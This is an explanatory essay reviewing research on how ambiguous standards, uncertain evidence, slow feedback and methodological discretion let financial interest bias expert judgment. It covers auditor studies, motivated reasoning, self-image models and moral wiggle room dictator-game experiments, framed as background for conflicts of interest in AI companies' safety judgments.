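# How ambiguity lets financial interest bias judgment, and which AI safety judgments are exposed

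## What makes a judgment ambiguous, and how bias would show there

A person has a financial interest in a judgment when they stand to gain or lose money depending on what they conclude. An auditor has one when a client might leave after an unwelcome opinion, and a surgeon has one when operating pays better than waiting. Self-serving bias is a systematic lean towards the conclusion that benefits the judge, whether or not the judge notices. Researchers who study conflicts of interest often hold that money produces this bias most easily when the right answer is unclear. This matters for AI safety because the companies that build AI models also make many of the judgments about whether those models are safe. No study has measured financial bias in those judgments directly, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

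Suppose a company pays an auditor to check the value of two of its assets. The first is a block of shares in a listed firm, to be valued at the market close on 31 December. The auditor looks up the price and multiplies it by the number of shares. The second is a stake in a private firm whose shares nobody has traded for years. Accounting rules in the United States require a "fair value" for such assets too, but Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) note in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that the figure has to rest on assumptions or expectations.

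The company would like both numbers to be high. Anyone with access to market data can show that the auditor has inflated the share price, but if the auditor accepts a generous growth forecast for the private firm, a careful colleague might have accepted it too. Pricing the shares is a checkable judgment, meaning others can soon test the answer against an agreed standard or outcome. Valuing the private stake is an ambiguous judgment, meaning competent, honest people with the same evidence could defend different answers.

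### Four sources of ambiguity

A judgment can be ambiguous because the standard is vague. An auditor may know exactly what a company spent developing a product and still find that the rules do not settle whether to treat the spending as an expense for this year or as an asset that will last several years.

The evidence can also be uncertain while the standard is exact. A building code may specify exactly what load a beam must carry, but the engineer certifying it can see only a rust stain and two core samples because the rest of the steel is inside concrete. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) makes much the same distinction between facts about which norm applies and facts about what an action does. In its example, a frequent flyer who accepts that needless emissions are wrong can avoid learning how much the flights emit, or can decide that a more lenient norm applies.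 With either kind of doubt, people have what economists call moral wiggle room, a way to act selfishly and still feel or look fair.

Slow or missing feedback is a separate problem. If a fund manager promises to beat a market index over the next ten years, the claim is precise, but clients will have paid ten years of fees before they can check it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein argue that people develop reliable intuition only where the environment offers valid cues and they get enough practice and feedback to learn them. Many professionals therefore have skill in only part of their work. Auditors, for example, may be good with "hard" data such as unpaid invoices and much weaker with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein also show how feedback can mislead, with the case of an early 20th-century physician who sensed which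 patients would develop typhoid and felt their tongues to confirm it. The physician did not wash between patients and so spread the disease, which made the predictions come true. Kahneman and Klein are writing about skill, not money, but by the same reasoning, a financially rewarding habit of judgment will go uncorrected without good feedback.

Finally, a judgment can be ambiguous because of discretion over method, the freedom to choose the procedure, evidence or cut-off that settles a question. A property valuer estimating a sale price has a clear target, reliable records of past sales and, if the house sells next month, quick feedback. But the valuer still decides which past sales count as comparable.

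Scientists have the same freedom, and Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, calculated how much it can raise the rate of false positives. They reviewed about 30 psychology articles and found that the cut-offs for excluding reaction times as "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Some articles used other rules, and none of the rules was plainly wrong. They also simulated researchers who study an effect that does not exist and who have four ordinary choices: which of two outcomes to report, whether to collect more data after a first look, whether to adjust for gender, and whether to drop one experimental condition. Under the usual standard, 5% of such studies should produce a false positive. Choosing between two outcomes was enough to raise the rate to 9.5%, and all four choices together raised it to 60.7%. Simmons and colleagues attributed the problem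 to ambiguity about the best choice combined with the researcher's wish for a result, not to malice.

The four sources of ambiguity often occur together, and the stake in the private firm has all of them. Distinguishing them is still useful because fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a more precise building code does not help the engineer see inside the concrete.

### The claim as an interaction

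In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The claim about money and ambiguity is that they interact, so that a financial interest shifts judgment *more* when the question is ambiguous. The table uses invented numbers for the share of verdicts that favour the client.

| Type of question | Expert has no stake | Expert gains from a favourable verdict | Effect of the stake |
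|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| Ambiguous | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects: (70 − 50) − (32 − 30) = 18 percentage points. It excludes the rise from 30% to 50% among experts with no stake, who may simply give clients the benefit of the doubt when a case is unclear.

A researcher who tested only ambiguous questions would find the 20-point difference and have good evidence of bias, but no evidence that ambiguity mattered, since the stake might have moved checkable verdicts by 20 points as well. This gap is common in real studies. Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases and told some that the company had hired them and others that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. But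 the experimenters chose all five cases because the rules gave no clear answer, so the result belongs only in the bottom row of the table.

Interactions are also harder to detect than simple effects. If each cell of the invented table contained one verdict from each of 100 experts, the 20-point effect would be almost three times its standard error, which most researchers would accept as solid. The 18-point interaction would be about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold. So ambiguity may still matter even if a small study finds bias but no significant interaction.

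The degree of ambiguity also matters. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) blamed distortions by honest auditors on the often subjective nature of bookkeeping, together with close ties to clients. They doubted that stricter accounting standards would help much because, in the words of a summary on Management And Accounting Web, "it takes very little ambiguity to generate biased judgments." If they are right, comparing slightly vague questions with very vague ones might show no interaction between ambiguity and financial interest. The contrast would appear only against questions that leave almost no room for interpretation.

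### Noise and bias

Ambiguity produces error even when nobody has a stake. Imagine five honest valuers who inspect a building worth 100 and report 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. Four of them are wrong, yet the average is exactly right. In conversation with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman defined bias as the average of error and noise as its variability, and gave the relation between them:

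mean squared error = bias² + noise²

For the five valuers, the bias is 0 and noise² is 200. If each had a reason to please the seller and raised their figure by 10, the bias would become 10, noise² would stay at 200, and the mean squared error would rise from 200 to 300. Most of the error would still be noise, and only the common shift in the payer's favour would be self-serving bias. A shared shift that helped nobody, such as one caused by excessive caution, would also count as bias in Kahneman's sense, but it would have nothing to do with money.

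Noise among professionals can be large. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic case to several people who do the same job and measures how much their answers differ. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, 828 executives expected experts to differ by about 10%. At one insurance company, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between adjusters valuing identical claims.

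Neither a noise audit nor a test for bias requires knowing the right answer. If a researcher randomly assigns experts to opposite sides and the two sides' average answers differ, the assignment has affected their judgment. But without a benchmark, the researcher cannot tell which side was more biased. A single valuation of 120 proves very little about the person who gave it, because it is within the range that honest valuers gave. So Kahneman's claim that people can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns down a qualified woman because she is a woman, seems too optimistic for ambiguous judgments about money.

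Noise also lets a payer get a favourable answer by choosing among honest ones. A seller who consults all five honest valuers and hires the one who said 120 gets a high figure without biasing anybody. In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, researchers do something similar on their own when they run several analyses and report one that gave a statistically significant result.

The best-known demonstration that researchers' results can vary even when no one is paying for a particular answer comes from social science. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. To remove incentives that might bias the work, they promised co-authorship to every team that finished, whatever its result. About a quarter of the estimates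 were significantly negative, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest showed no clear effect. The teams' freedom to choose their methods probably doesn't explain all of this variation. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, the sociologist Engzell (2023) objected that the teams were testing several hypotheses at once, since the data held at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support. If so, part of the variation came from a vague question.

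Researchers dispute whether the same data also show a lean. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects and teams against it found more negative ones, mostly because they chose different statistical models. The motive here would be political, not financial. The raw differences between the groups were small and became large only after an adjustment for the researchers' academic disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argued that a coding error had in effect excluded four teams that contradicted the pattern, and that the lean was no longer significant after they corrected it. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the critics ran 84 models and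 found no significant lean in 81. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error. All sides accept that the teams' results were spread out, but the evidence for a lean looks fragile. Bias is generally harder to establish than spread, because it requires a pattern in who reached which answer.

### Deliberate and sincere distortion

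An expert who leans towards the payer may believe that a firm is worth $14 million and write down $18 million, which is deliberate misreporting, or may have come to believe the $18 million, which is sincere distortion. The difference matters for remedies because a fine gives a liar a reason to stop but gives little guidance to someone who already feels honest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* attributes auditors' lack of impartiality to sincerely biased judgment, not corruption.

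One way to tell lying from sincere bias is to ask for a private answer and pay for accuracy, which should lead a liar to drop the slant. Moore and colleagues tried this with 112 paid volunteers in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company, and the agents advised their own side on its value. Each agent then gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw, with a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by impartial experts. The sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by $0.13 million, when they were $4.2 million below the experts.

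This is good evidence that distortion can be sincere, but much weaker evidence that money causes it. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more as their client's deal improved, and some hoped for a further payment that the client could award. The form of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, and even the agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing by taking sides, leaned towards their clients. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a partisan mattered more than the reward. But the sums were tiny, and with 56 agents across six conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of pay. Real auditors have both a fee and a relationship with the client, so the effects of the two are hard to separate outside a laboratory.

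Philosophers disagree about how to describe the sincere case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), some hold that self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves, while others think a desire biases their belief without any such intention. Alfred Mele, who holds the second view, lists conditions that are jointly sufficient for self-deception, one of which is that the person's own evidence favours the opposite conclusion. When a judgment is ambiguous, the evidence may not favour the opposite conclusion, so an auditor who sincerely settles on the convenient end of a defensible range could be biased without meeting Mele's conditions. This is part of why people find such a bias so hard to notice in themselves.

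### What each kind of study can show

A laboratory experiment can hold the pay constant and change only the ambiguity, for example by making the evidence clear for some people and vague for others. It can fill all four cells of the table, and random assignment rules out most other explanations. However, the stakes are usually small and the tasks simple. In experiments with working professionals, the participants have real expertise, but the client is often imaginary.

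Records of real decisions involve real fees and consequences, but no experimenter assigned the ambiguity, and unclear cases tend to differ from clear ones in other ways. They may come from larger clients, carry higher fees or go to experts whom the client picked for being accommodating. An analyst can adjust for such differences only as far as the records describe them. Records also cover more years than most experiments, so they can show outcomes that were unknown at the time of the decision, such as the default of a loan that looked sound when it was approved.

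## Theories of why ambiguity would let financial interest in

If money shifts judgment more on ambiguous questions than on checkable ones, something must limit its effect on the checkable ones. Psychologists have mostly suggested that people need reasons for their conclusions, while economists have mostly suggested that people want to keep thinking well of themselves. A less charitable explanation is that people are afraid of getting caught. All three would produce the same basic pattern, so telling them apart requires more specific predictions.

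### The need for a justification

The best-known psychological account is motivated reasoning, in which people's desired conclusion shapes how they weigh evidence. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and reach it only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer.

In Kunda's account, people search their memory for facts and rules that support what they want to believe, then combine them into new beliefs that support it further. A student who hopes to do well may recall more past successes than failures and then work out why their personality suits academic work. The student feels objective because they do not notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind. An auditor valuing a stake in a private firm could likewise selectively recall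 similar firms that grew quickly. Such a search would not help with a listed share, which has only one closing price.

Much of Kunda's evidence for this limit is that people's views shift only partway toward what they want to believe. In one type of experiment, researchers persuade people to say something they do not believe, which gives them a motive to believe it. People who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it, but they still opposed it. People who had described a dull task as exciting later rated it 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5. Kunda inferred that they had consulted their real opinions and could change them only to a limited extent. Kunda acknowledged that this evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured people's final views and not how they reached them.

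Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg's study of self-ratings, which Kunda also reviewed, comes closer to testing ambiguity itself. People were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings, such as sensitivity, than on traits with a clear meaning. The tendency shrank when the researchers gave them specific definitions. This fits the idea that vague standards make room for flattering conclusions. But nobody was paid to reach a particular answer, and some of the flattering answers may have been correct. If each person defines sensitivity by the things they do well, most people can be above average by their own definition.

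Critics in the 1970s objected more generally to this kind of research, arguing that people might reach pleasant conclusions because their past experience made those conclusions plausible. For example, an auditor who has worked with an honest client for ten years has good reason to trust the client's forecasts. Assigning the financial interest at random deals with much of this problem.

Christopher Hsee's *Elastic Justification* (1996) applied a similar idea to temptations that people know they should resist. It distinguished justifiable factors, which a judge thinks should count, from unjustifiable ones, which the judge wants to count but knows should not. The theory is that an unjustifiable factor sways the decision when the justifiable one is uncertain, or "elastic".

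Suppose a manager has to choose the cheaper of two suppliers, and one of them is a friend. If the friend quotes $110,000 and the competitor quotes $100,000, the manager has no excuse for choosing the friend. But if the friend quotes "$90,000 to $120,000, depending on materials", the manager can assume that materials will be cheap, and so favor the friend while appearing to decide on price.

### Protecting a self-image

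Kunda's theory does not explain why people would care about persuading an observer who is not there. Economists have tried to explain this with models in which people judge themselves by their own behaviour. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews this work, much of which builds on models by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole.

These models assume that people do not know exactly how honest or generous they are. People start with a belief about this and want it to be favourable. They can avoid evidence that might threaten the belief, pay little attention to it or forget it later. They then act on whatever belief remains. Afterwards they may remember what they did better than why they did it, so they infer what kind of person they are from their actions. Anticipating this inference gives them a reason to avoid actions that would look bad in retrospect.

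Ambiguity matters because it weakens the inference. Imagine an auditor who thinks there is a 50% chance that they are the sort of person who favours clients. Suppose such a person always approves the client's accounts, while an honest auditor never approves accounts that are clearly wrong and approves half of the ambiguous ones. If the auditor approves accounts that are clearly wrong, the probability that they are honest falls to zero. After approving ambiguous accounts, it falls only to one third:

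(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

The approval still counts against the auditor, but much less, so a fee too small to buy an approval in the clear case can be enough in the ambiguous one.

People can also create ambiguity by choosing not to find something out. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, give the example of Enron executives who argued at trial that they had not known of any fraud, although they had told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounting. Their model shows how such ignorance can work as an excuse even to oneself, which is puzzling because the person knows they chose it.

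In the model, a person can take an action that costs them *c* and may benefit others by *W*. The benefit is either *w* or zero, and the person can pay *k* to find out which before deciding. Their utility is

u = a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ]

Here *a* is 1 if the person helps and 0 if not, and *I* is 1 if they look at the information and 0 if not. θ is how much they care about others. E[θ] is an observer's estimate of θ, based on the person's behaviour, and μ is how much the person cares about that estimate. The observer can be someone else or the person's own future self, who remembers the behaviour but has no direct access to the motive.

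Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a fifth of people care only about their own money, and everyone else has a θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Helping costs 20 and has an 80% chance of bringing others a benefit of 27. Looking is free, half of the purely selfish people happen to look, and μ is 10 for everyone else. In equilibrium, people with a θ above 0.5 look and help if help is needed. The rest, apart from the purely selfish, do not look and do not help. The observer can then draw these conclusions:

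| Behaviour | Average θ of people who behave this way |
|---|---|
| Looks, learns that help is needed, helps | 0.75 |
| Looks, learns that help is not needed, does not help | 0.60 |
| Does not look, does not help | 0.20 |
| Looks, learns that help is needed, does not help | 0 |

The average θ in the whole population is 0.40, so choosing ignorance damages a person's image, but less than knowingly refusing to help, which only purely selfish people do.

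Someone with a θ of 0.48 gets 10 × 0.20 = 2 if they do not look. If they look and help is needed, helping gives them 0.48 × 27 − 20 + 7.5 = 0.46, slightly more than the zero they would get from refusing. If they look and help is not needed, they get a good image, worth 6, without having to help. On average, looking gives them 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 6, or about 1.57, so they prefer not to look, even though they would have helped if somebody had told them help was needed. *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), the published version of the paper, similarly describes ignorance as preserving the idea that one would have behaved well with full information.

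This model explains a choice to stay ignorant better than it explains a biased opinion. The person in the example correctly judges the odds that help is needed and what their own behaviour implies. Bénabou and Henkel point out that people who fully understood their own selective memory and attention would correct for it, so their beliefs would be right on average. To explain a self-serving false belief, such as that a client's firm is worth more than it is, the theory must therefore also assume that people are at least partly naive about their own reasoning. Bénabou and Henkel think there is good evidence for this, for example in studies where people who conveniently misremember test results end up with inflated views of their own intelligence.

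Even when people do avoid information, self-image may explain only part of the avoidance. Bénabou and Henkel describe experiments by Exley and Kessler, who attribute about 19% to 34% of the avoidance to self-image. Many participants avoided the information even when they had no money at stake, perhaps because they were confused or not paying attention.

### How far an expert would lean

A very simple model puts the core of these theories into one formula. It is an illustration and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose a valuer can raise a figure by *x* million dollars above their honest best estimate, and chooses *x* to maximise

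b·x − x²/(2w)

The incentive, *b*, is what each extra million is worth to the valuer. The width of the defensible range, *w*, is how far apart honest and competent valuers' figures could be. The second term is the discomfort of leaning, which grows faster as the lean gets larger. The same lean causes more discomfort when the range is narrow.

The valuer should keep leaning until a little more would add as much discomfort as reward. At that point b = x/w, so the best lean is x = b·w. With b = 0.5, the lean is $1 million when w = 2 and $0.1 million when w = 0.2. However large the incentive b, the lean shrinks to zero as the ambiguity w does. The lean is also zero when b = 0, so ambiguity alone doesn't produce one.

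In the model, pay therefore has a larger effect when there is more ambiguity. Doubling *b* from 0.5 to 1 adds $1 million to the lean in the wide case but only $0.1 million in the narrow one.

The exact result depends on how the discomfort grows. Kunda's theory might suit a sharper limit, where the valuer feels no discomfort inside the defensible range and cannot go outside it. The valuer would then go to the edge of the range for any incentive, however small. Ambiguity would matter just as much, but an experiment comparing small and large bonuses would find no difference between their effects.

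### Deliberate misreporting

The same formula also applies to a valuer who is lying. Suppose the valuer knows the honest figure and worries only about a fine. The chance of getting caught is x/(2w), since a given exaggeration is harder to prove when honest valuers disagree widely. The fine is *x*, so the expected fine is x²/(2w). This is the same as the discomfort in the previous model, so the best lean is again b·w. With b = 0.5, the valuer accepts a 25% chance of getting caught whether w is 2 or 0.2, but exaggerates by $1 million in the first case and only $0.1 million in the second.

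A study that finds more bias under ambiguity supports the claim that ambiguity lets financial interest bias judgment, but it doesn't show whether its participants were deceiving themselves. Records of real decisions are especially hard to interpret because ambiguity usually makes an opinion both easier to justify and harder to punish.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh more than rewards and penalties when they misreport. In *Stretching the Truth*, Schweitzer and Hsee (2002) reported four experiments on how people communicate uncertain information that only they have. The vagueness of the information limited what people reported even when the costs and benefits of misreporting stayed the same. A liar who cared only about rewards and penalties should have ignored the vagueness. But this does not prove that people believed what they reported. Someone who dislikes telling outright lies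 might still deliberately distort a report by choosing the most convenient figure in a vague range.

### Telling the two accounts apart

One way to test whether people deliberately misreport or read the evidence in a biased way is to vary when they learn about their incentive. Someone who deliberately misreports just needs to know which answer pays by the time they report, so it should not matter whether they learn this before or after seeing the evidence. The order should matter a great deal if the incentive biases how they read the evidence. Kunda described a similar pattern in experiments by Philip Tetlock, where telling people that they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they heard this before they saw the information.

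*Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2020) used the order of information in this way, following the earlier *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy and colleagues, 2020). Participants recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2, for an expected return of $1.20. Product B was equally likely to be good, with an expected return of $1.60, or bad, with an expected return of $0.80. Each adviser saw one random draw from product B and learned which product would earn them a commission.

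Before the draw, the two products have the same expected return. If the draw shows $0, the chance that B is good falls from 50% to 25%, and B's expected return falls to $1.00. An honest adviser should then recommend A. But if an adviser who earns a commission on B pays little attention to the draw, they will still put the chance that B is good near 50%, and the products will seem almost equally good. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, building on Bénabou and Tirole's work, theorize that people find it easier to discount the draw if they already know which product earns them a commission.

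Their results fit this theory. When the commission conflicted with the client's interest, advisers who saw the draw before learning about the commission gave the better recommendation more often than those who learned about the commission first. An adviser who simply misreported to earn the commission would have behaved the same way in either order.

In a later experiment, advisers could choose whether to see the commission or the draw first. 41% were willing to pay to see the commission first, and 30% were willing to pay to see the draw first, but the computer sometimes gave them the opposite order. When advisers got the order they wanted, those who had chosen to see the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who had chosen to see the draw first. When they got the opposite order, the gap disappeared, so it can't be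 explained only by more selfish people choosing to see the commission first.

Some of these advisers seem to have deliberately arranged to be biased later, since ordinary liars would have had no reason to pay for a particular order. A person can apparently intend to create the conditions for a sincere mistake, so distortion may sometimes start as deliberate and become sincere.

Another test is to pay people for accurate private answers, as Moore and colleagues did. Their agents' valuations were still slanted, which suggests the bias was sincere. In Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiment, advisers who asked to see the commission first, and did, ended up with beliefs closer to the starting 50%, as they would if they had discounted the draw. Neither result is conclusive, because participants may want to appear consistent to the experimenter, and a small accuracy bonus may not outweigh that.

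The remaining test is what experts choose for themselves. Suppose an adviser recommends a fund with high fees because it pays a commission, and later picks a fund for their own pension, with no commission. An adviser who was lying to clients should pick a cheaper fund, while one who had convinced themselves that the expensive one was better should buy it too.

This test needs an adviser in similar circumstances to the client, since a fund that suits a 35-year-old may be wrong for someone about to retire. It also needs a comparison with advisers who never had a commission to earn, because an adviser who buys the expensive fund is probably sincere but may have believed in it before anyone offered them money.

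## Experiments on sharing money when the consequences can be left unclear

Much of the evidence on moral wiggle room comes from a game in which one person divides a few dollars with a stranger. Many people give away money they could keep. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked whether these people cared about the stranger or mainly disliked appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. If appearances were their main concern, they should give less when it is unclear whether a selfish choice harms the stranger.

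### The game

In the open version, a participant called the dictator chooses between two options. Option A pays the dictator $6 and an anonymous recipient $1, and option B pays them $5 each. Only 26% of dictators chose A, which paid them $1 more than B and the recipient $4 less.

In the hidden version, the dictator still gets $6 from A and $5 from B, but a coin flip determines what the recipient gets:

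| | Interests conflict | Interests align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Dictator $6, recipient $1 | Dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| Option B | Dictator $5, recipient $5 | Dictator $5, recipient $1 |

Before choosing, dictators can click a button to see which column applies. Clicking is free, but Spiekermann reports that 44% did not do it. Among dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, about half didn't click. All of those who didn't click took A, as did a quarter of those who clicked. Overall, 63% of the dictators in this position took A, compared with 26% in the open version.

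Someone who wants the recipient to get a fair amount should click, because that is the only way to find out which option is fair. The result is hard to reconcile with theories in which people care only about how much each person ends up with. But the dictators' concern for fairness may still have been sincere. Spiekermann suggests that some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help.

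In another version, two dictators share the responsibility. If both choose A, they get $6 each and the recipient gets $1. Otherwise, all three get $5. According to Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, 65% of dictators chose A in this version. A dictator's choice matters only if the other dictator has chosen A. Choosing A then gives the dictator $1 more and the recipient $4 less, as before, but it also gives the other dictator $1 more, which may make A feel less selfish.

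This version is probably weak evidence about ambiguity. In *What's moral wiggle room?* (2024), Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues point out that a recipient who gets $1 knows that both dictators chose A. They think the extra selfishness more likely comes from people feeling less responsible when they act in a group. The effect may also be less reliable than the original figure suggests. Kirchkamp and Strobel had dictators decide alone, with another person or with a computer, and reported only a small, statistically insignificant effect on choices.

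The last version has a timer. If the dictator takes too long, a computer picks A or B with equal probability, and the recipient never learns who decided. A dictator can choose A, and the recipient may think the computer did. Or the dictator can wait and have a 50% chance of getting the extra dollar without choosing it. Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, reports that selfish choices were again more common than in the open version, and that several dictators ran out of time even though they seem to have had enough.

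### Does the result replicate?

One early worry was that people might not click only because clicking takes effort or delays their payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, only one of which showed the recipient's payoffs. Looking and not looking now took the same effort, and not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. Still, 53% of dictators chose not to look. The share of dictators who chose selfishly was 22% in the open version and 78% in the hidden version when interests conflicted.

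This experiment had only 27 dictators. The percentages fit two selfish choices out of nine in the open version and seven out of nine in the hidden one. Larson and Capra's p-value of 0.028 matches a one-sided test on those counts, while a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The replication supports the original result but would not be convincing on its own.

Professionals usually deal with people who have chosen to trust them, which might make excuses less tempting. Regner tested this by first letting the recipient either trust the other player with the choice or take a small, safe payoff for both. When the consequences were clear, only 1 of 16 trusted players made the selfish choice. With the timer, 8 of the 20 who chose in time made the selfish choice, and another four ran out of time. Regner also describes a trust experiment by van der Weele and colleagues (2014) in which a similar timer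 had no effect, but the two results are hard to compare because sharing cost the trusted player much more there (€20 or €40).

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of the hidden-information game. Forty percent of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them. That is less than half the 37-point drop in the original experiment.

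Results vary a lot around the averages. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews 14 of the published studies closest to the original, in which the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%. It also lists more recent successful replications, some with online participants. But other researchers found no effect in Norwegian samples and in some donation and trust experiments.

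Small details of the design seem to explain part of this. People avoid information much less when they have to make an explicit choice about it, and less still when they see it unless they opt out. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), a research plan published before the main data collection, reports an attempt to reproduce the original result online with 116 pairs of participants. Selfish choices were more common in the hidden version, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.148). About half of the recruits dropped out before the experiment started, which may have affected the result. In the pilot studies, changes to the wording or screen layout moved the share of participants who avoided the information from almost none to a majority.

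The researchers then redesigned the experiment to make ignorance more likely, because they wanted to study how a third person affects people who avoid information. For example, they put the option to look on the same screen as options A and B, and did not draw attention to it. The rate of avoidance in these experiments therefore depends partly on how the experimenter designs them. The 40% figure is an average over the designs that researchers happened to use, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in an audit firm or a hospital.

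### Excuses, indifference and inattention

People might avoid information about the consequences because they want an excuse, because they are too selfish for it to matter to them, or because they aren't paying attention. Vu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing people who chose to look with people who had no choice about it. According to Medical Xpress (2023), those who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous. This suggests that less generous people avoid the information more often, as they would if they wanted an excuse.

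As a rough calculation, suppose half of people are generous when they know the consequences, and 40% avoid finding out when they can. If the avoiders were a random cross-section, 50% of the people who looked would be generous, the same share as when everyone knows. If all the avoiders would have been selfish even when informed, 83% of the people who looked would be generous, a gap of 33 points. A gap of 7 points implies that around 40% of the avoiders would have been generous if told the consequences. If all the avoiders choose selfishly when they don't know, generosity falls by about 16 points, close to what Vu and colleagues found.

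Many of the people who left the consequences unclear would apparently have shared otherwise, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. But the calculation doesn't show whether they wanted an excuse or just missed the button.

In the experiment by Dana and colleagues, every dictator had money at stake, so the results could not show how many would have skipped the information if they had nothing to gain. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) tested this by adding people who chose between the same options on behalf of two strangers. These people gained nothing from either option and so did not need an excuse, which means any avoidance among them must have had another cause.

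Across six studies with 6,421 participants, 62% to 73% of people with a stake avoided information about the consequences, but so did 41% to 56% of people without one. Exley and Kessler attribute only the difference between the two groups, which is 14% to 34% of all the avoidance, to concerns about image. (Bénabou and Henkel give a range of 19% to 34%, which omits the study with the lowest figure.) A common earlier method would have put the share at 40% to 56%. It compared the number of people who avoid the information with the number who are selfish when they know the consequences, and so counted inattentive people as looking for an excuse.

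The study with the lowest figure used payoffs a tenth the size of the original ones, so A paid the first person 60 cents and B paid them 50 cents.

| Who receives the two payoffs | Share who avoided the information |
|---|---|
| The participant and a stranger | 65% |
| Two strangers | 56% |
| The participant receives both | 55% |
| The participant and a stranger, with a required choice about whether to look | 21% |

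In the third row, people did not look at information about their own money. Looking and then choosing the better option would have earned them $1.05 on average, while taking A without looking earned 90 cents. Wanting a moral excuse can't explain why they gave up an average of 15 cents, so this is good evidence that many participants were confused, lazy or not paying attention.

The last row is harder to interpret. Forcing people to choose whether to look might help those who had overlooked the option, but it might also weaken the excuse, since it is harder to feel innocent after explicitly refusing to look. Exley and Kessler found a similar drop, from 45% to 20%, among people who were choosing for two strangers whose interests did not conflict. These people needed no excuse, so at least some of the effect must come from making the option harder to miss.

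These results weaken but do not rule out the claim that people avoid information to protect their self-image. A financial stake still increased avoidance by 9 to 21 percentage points, although the smallest of these differences was only marginally significant. In four of the five studies that tested it, the opportunity to avoid information made selfish choices 20 to 28 points more common. In the fifth, the increase was 7 points and not significant. Whether the dictator wanted an excuse or was distracted makes no difference to the recipient, but it matters for prevention because a simple prompt might be enough for a distracted person.

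Inattention and self-interest may also be harder to separate than this suggests. A customer who is careless with restaurant bills should overpay about as often as they underpay. If they mostly underpay, carelessness doesn't fully explain the mistakes, even if every one feels honest. Exley and Kessler studied this kind of pattern in *Motivated Errors* (2024), which Grossman and Hua describe as careful evidence that people make self-serving mistakes in many kinds of confusing decisions. If that is right, some of what looks like ordinary confusion in an expert with a stake in the outcome could be bias.

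### Risk as an excuse

Several experiments leave the uncertainty unresolved, which brings them closer to the situation of an auditor valuing a private firm, who usually can't find out how it will perform. Exley (2016) had people choose between a sure amount and a lottery, and varied whether each went to the participant or to a charity. According to Regner, people responded to risk in a self-serving way, and did so again when another participant replaced the charity. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues describe this as behaving selfishly while appearing cautious about risk or keen on it.

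For example, suppose someone can either keep $10 or give a charity a 90% chance of $20. They keep the $10 and say they don't like gambling with donations. That may be true, but if they would also give up a sure $10 for the charity to get the same gamble for themselves, their dislike of risk seems to depend on who benefits. Inattention is a less obvious explanation here than in the hidden-information game, because there is no button to overlook.

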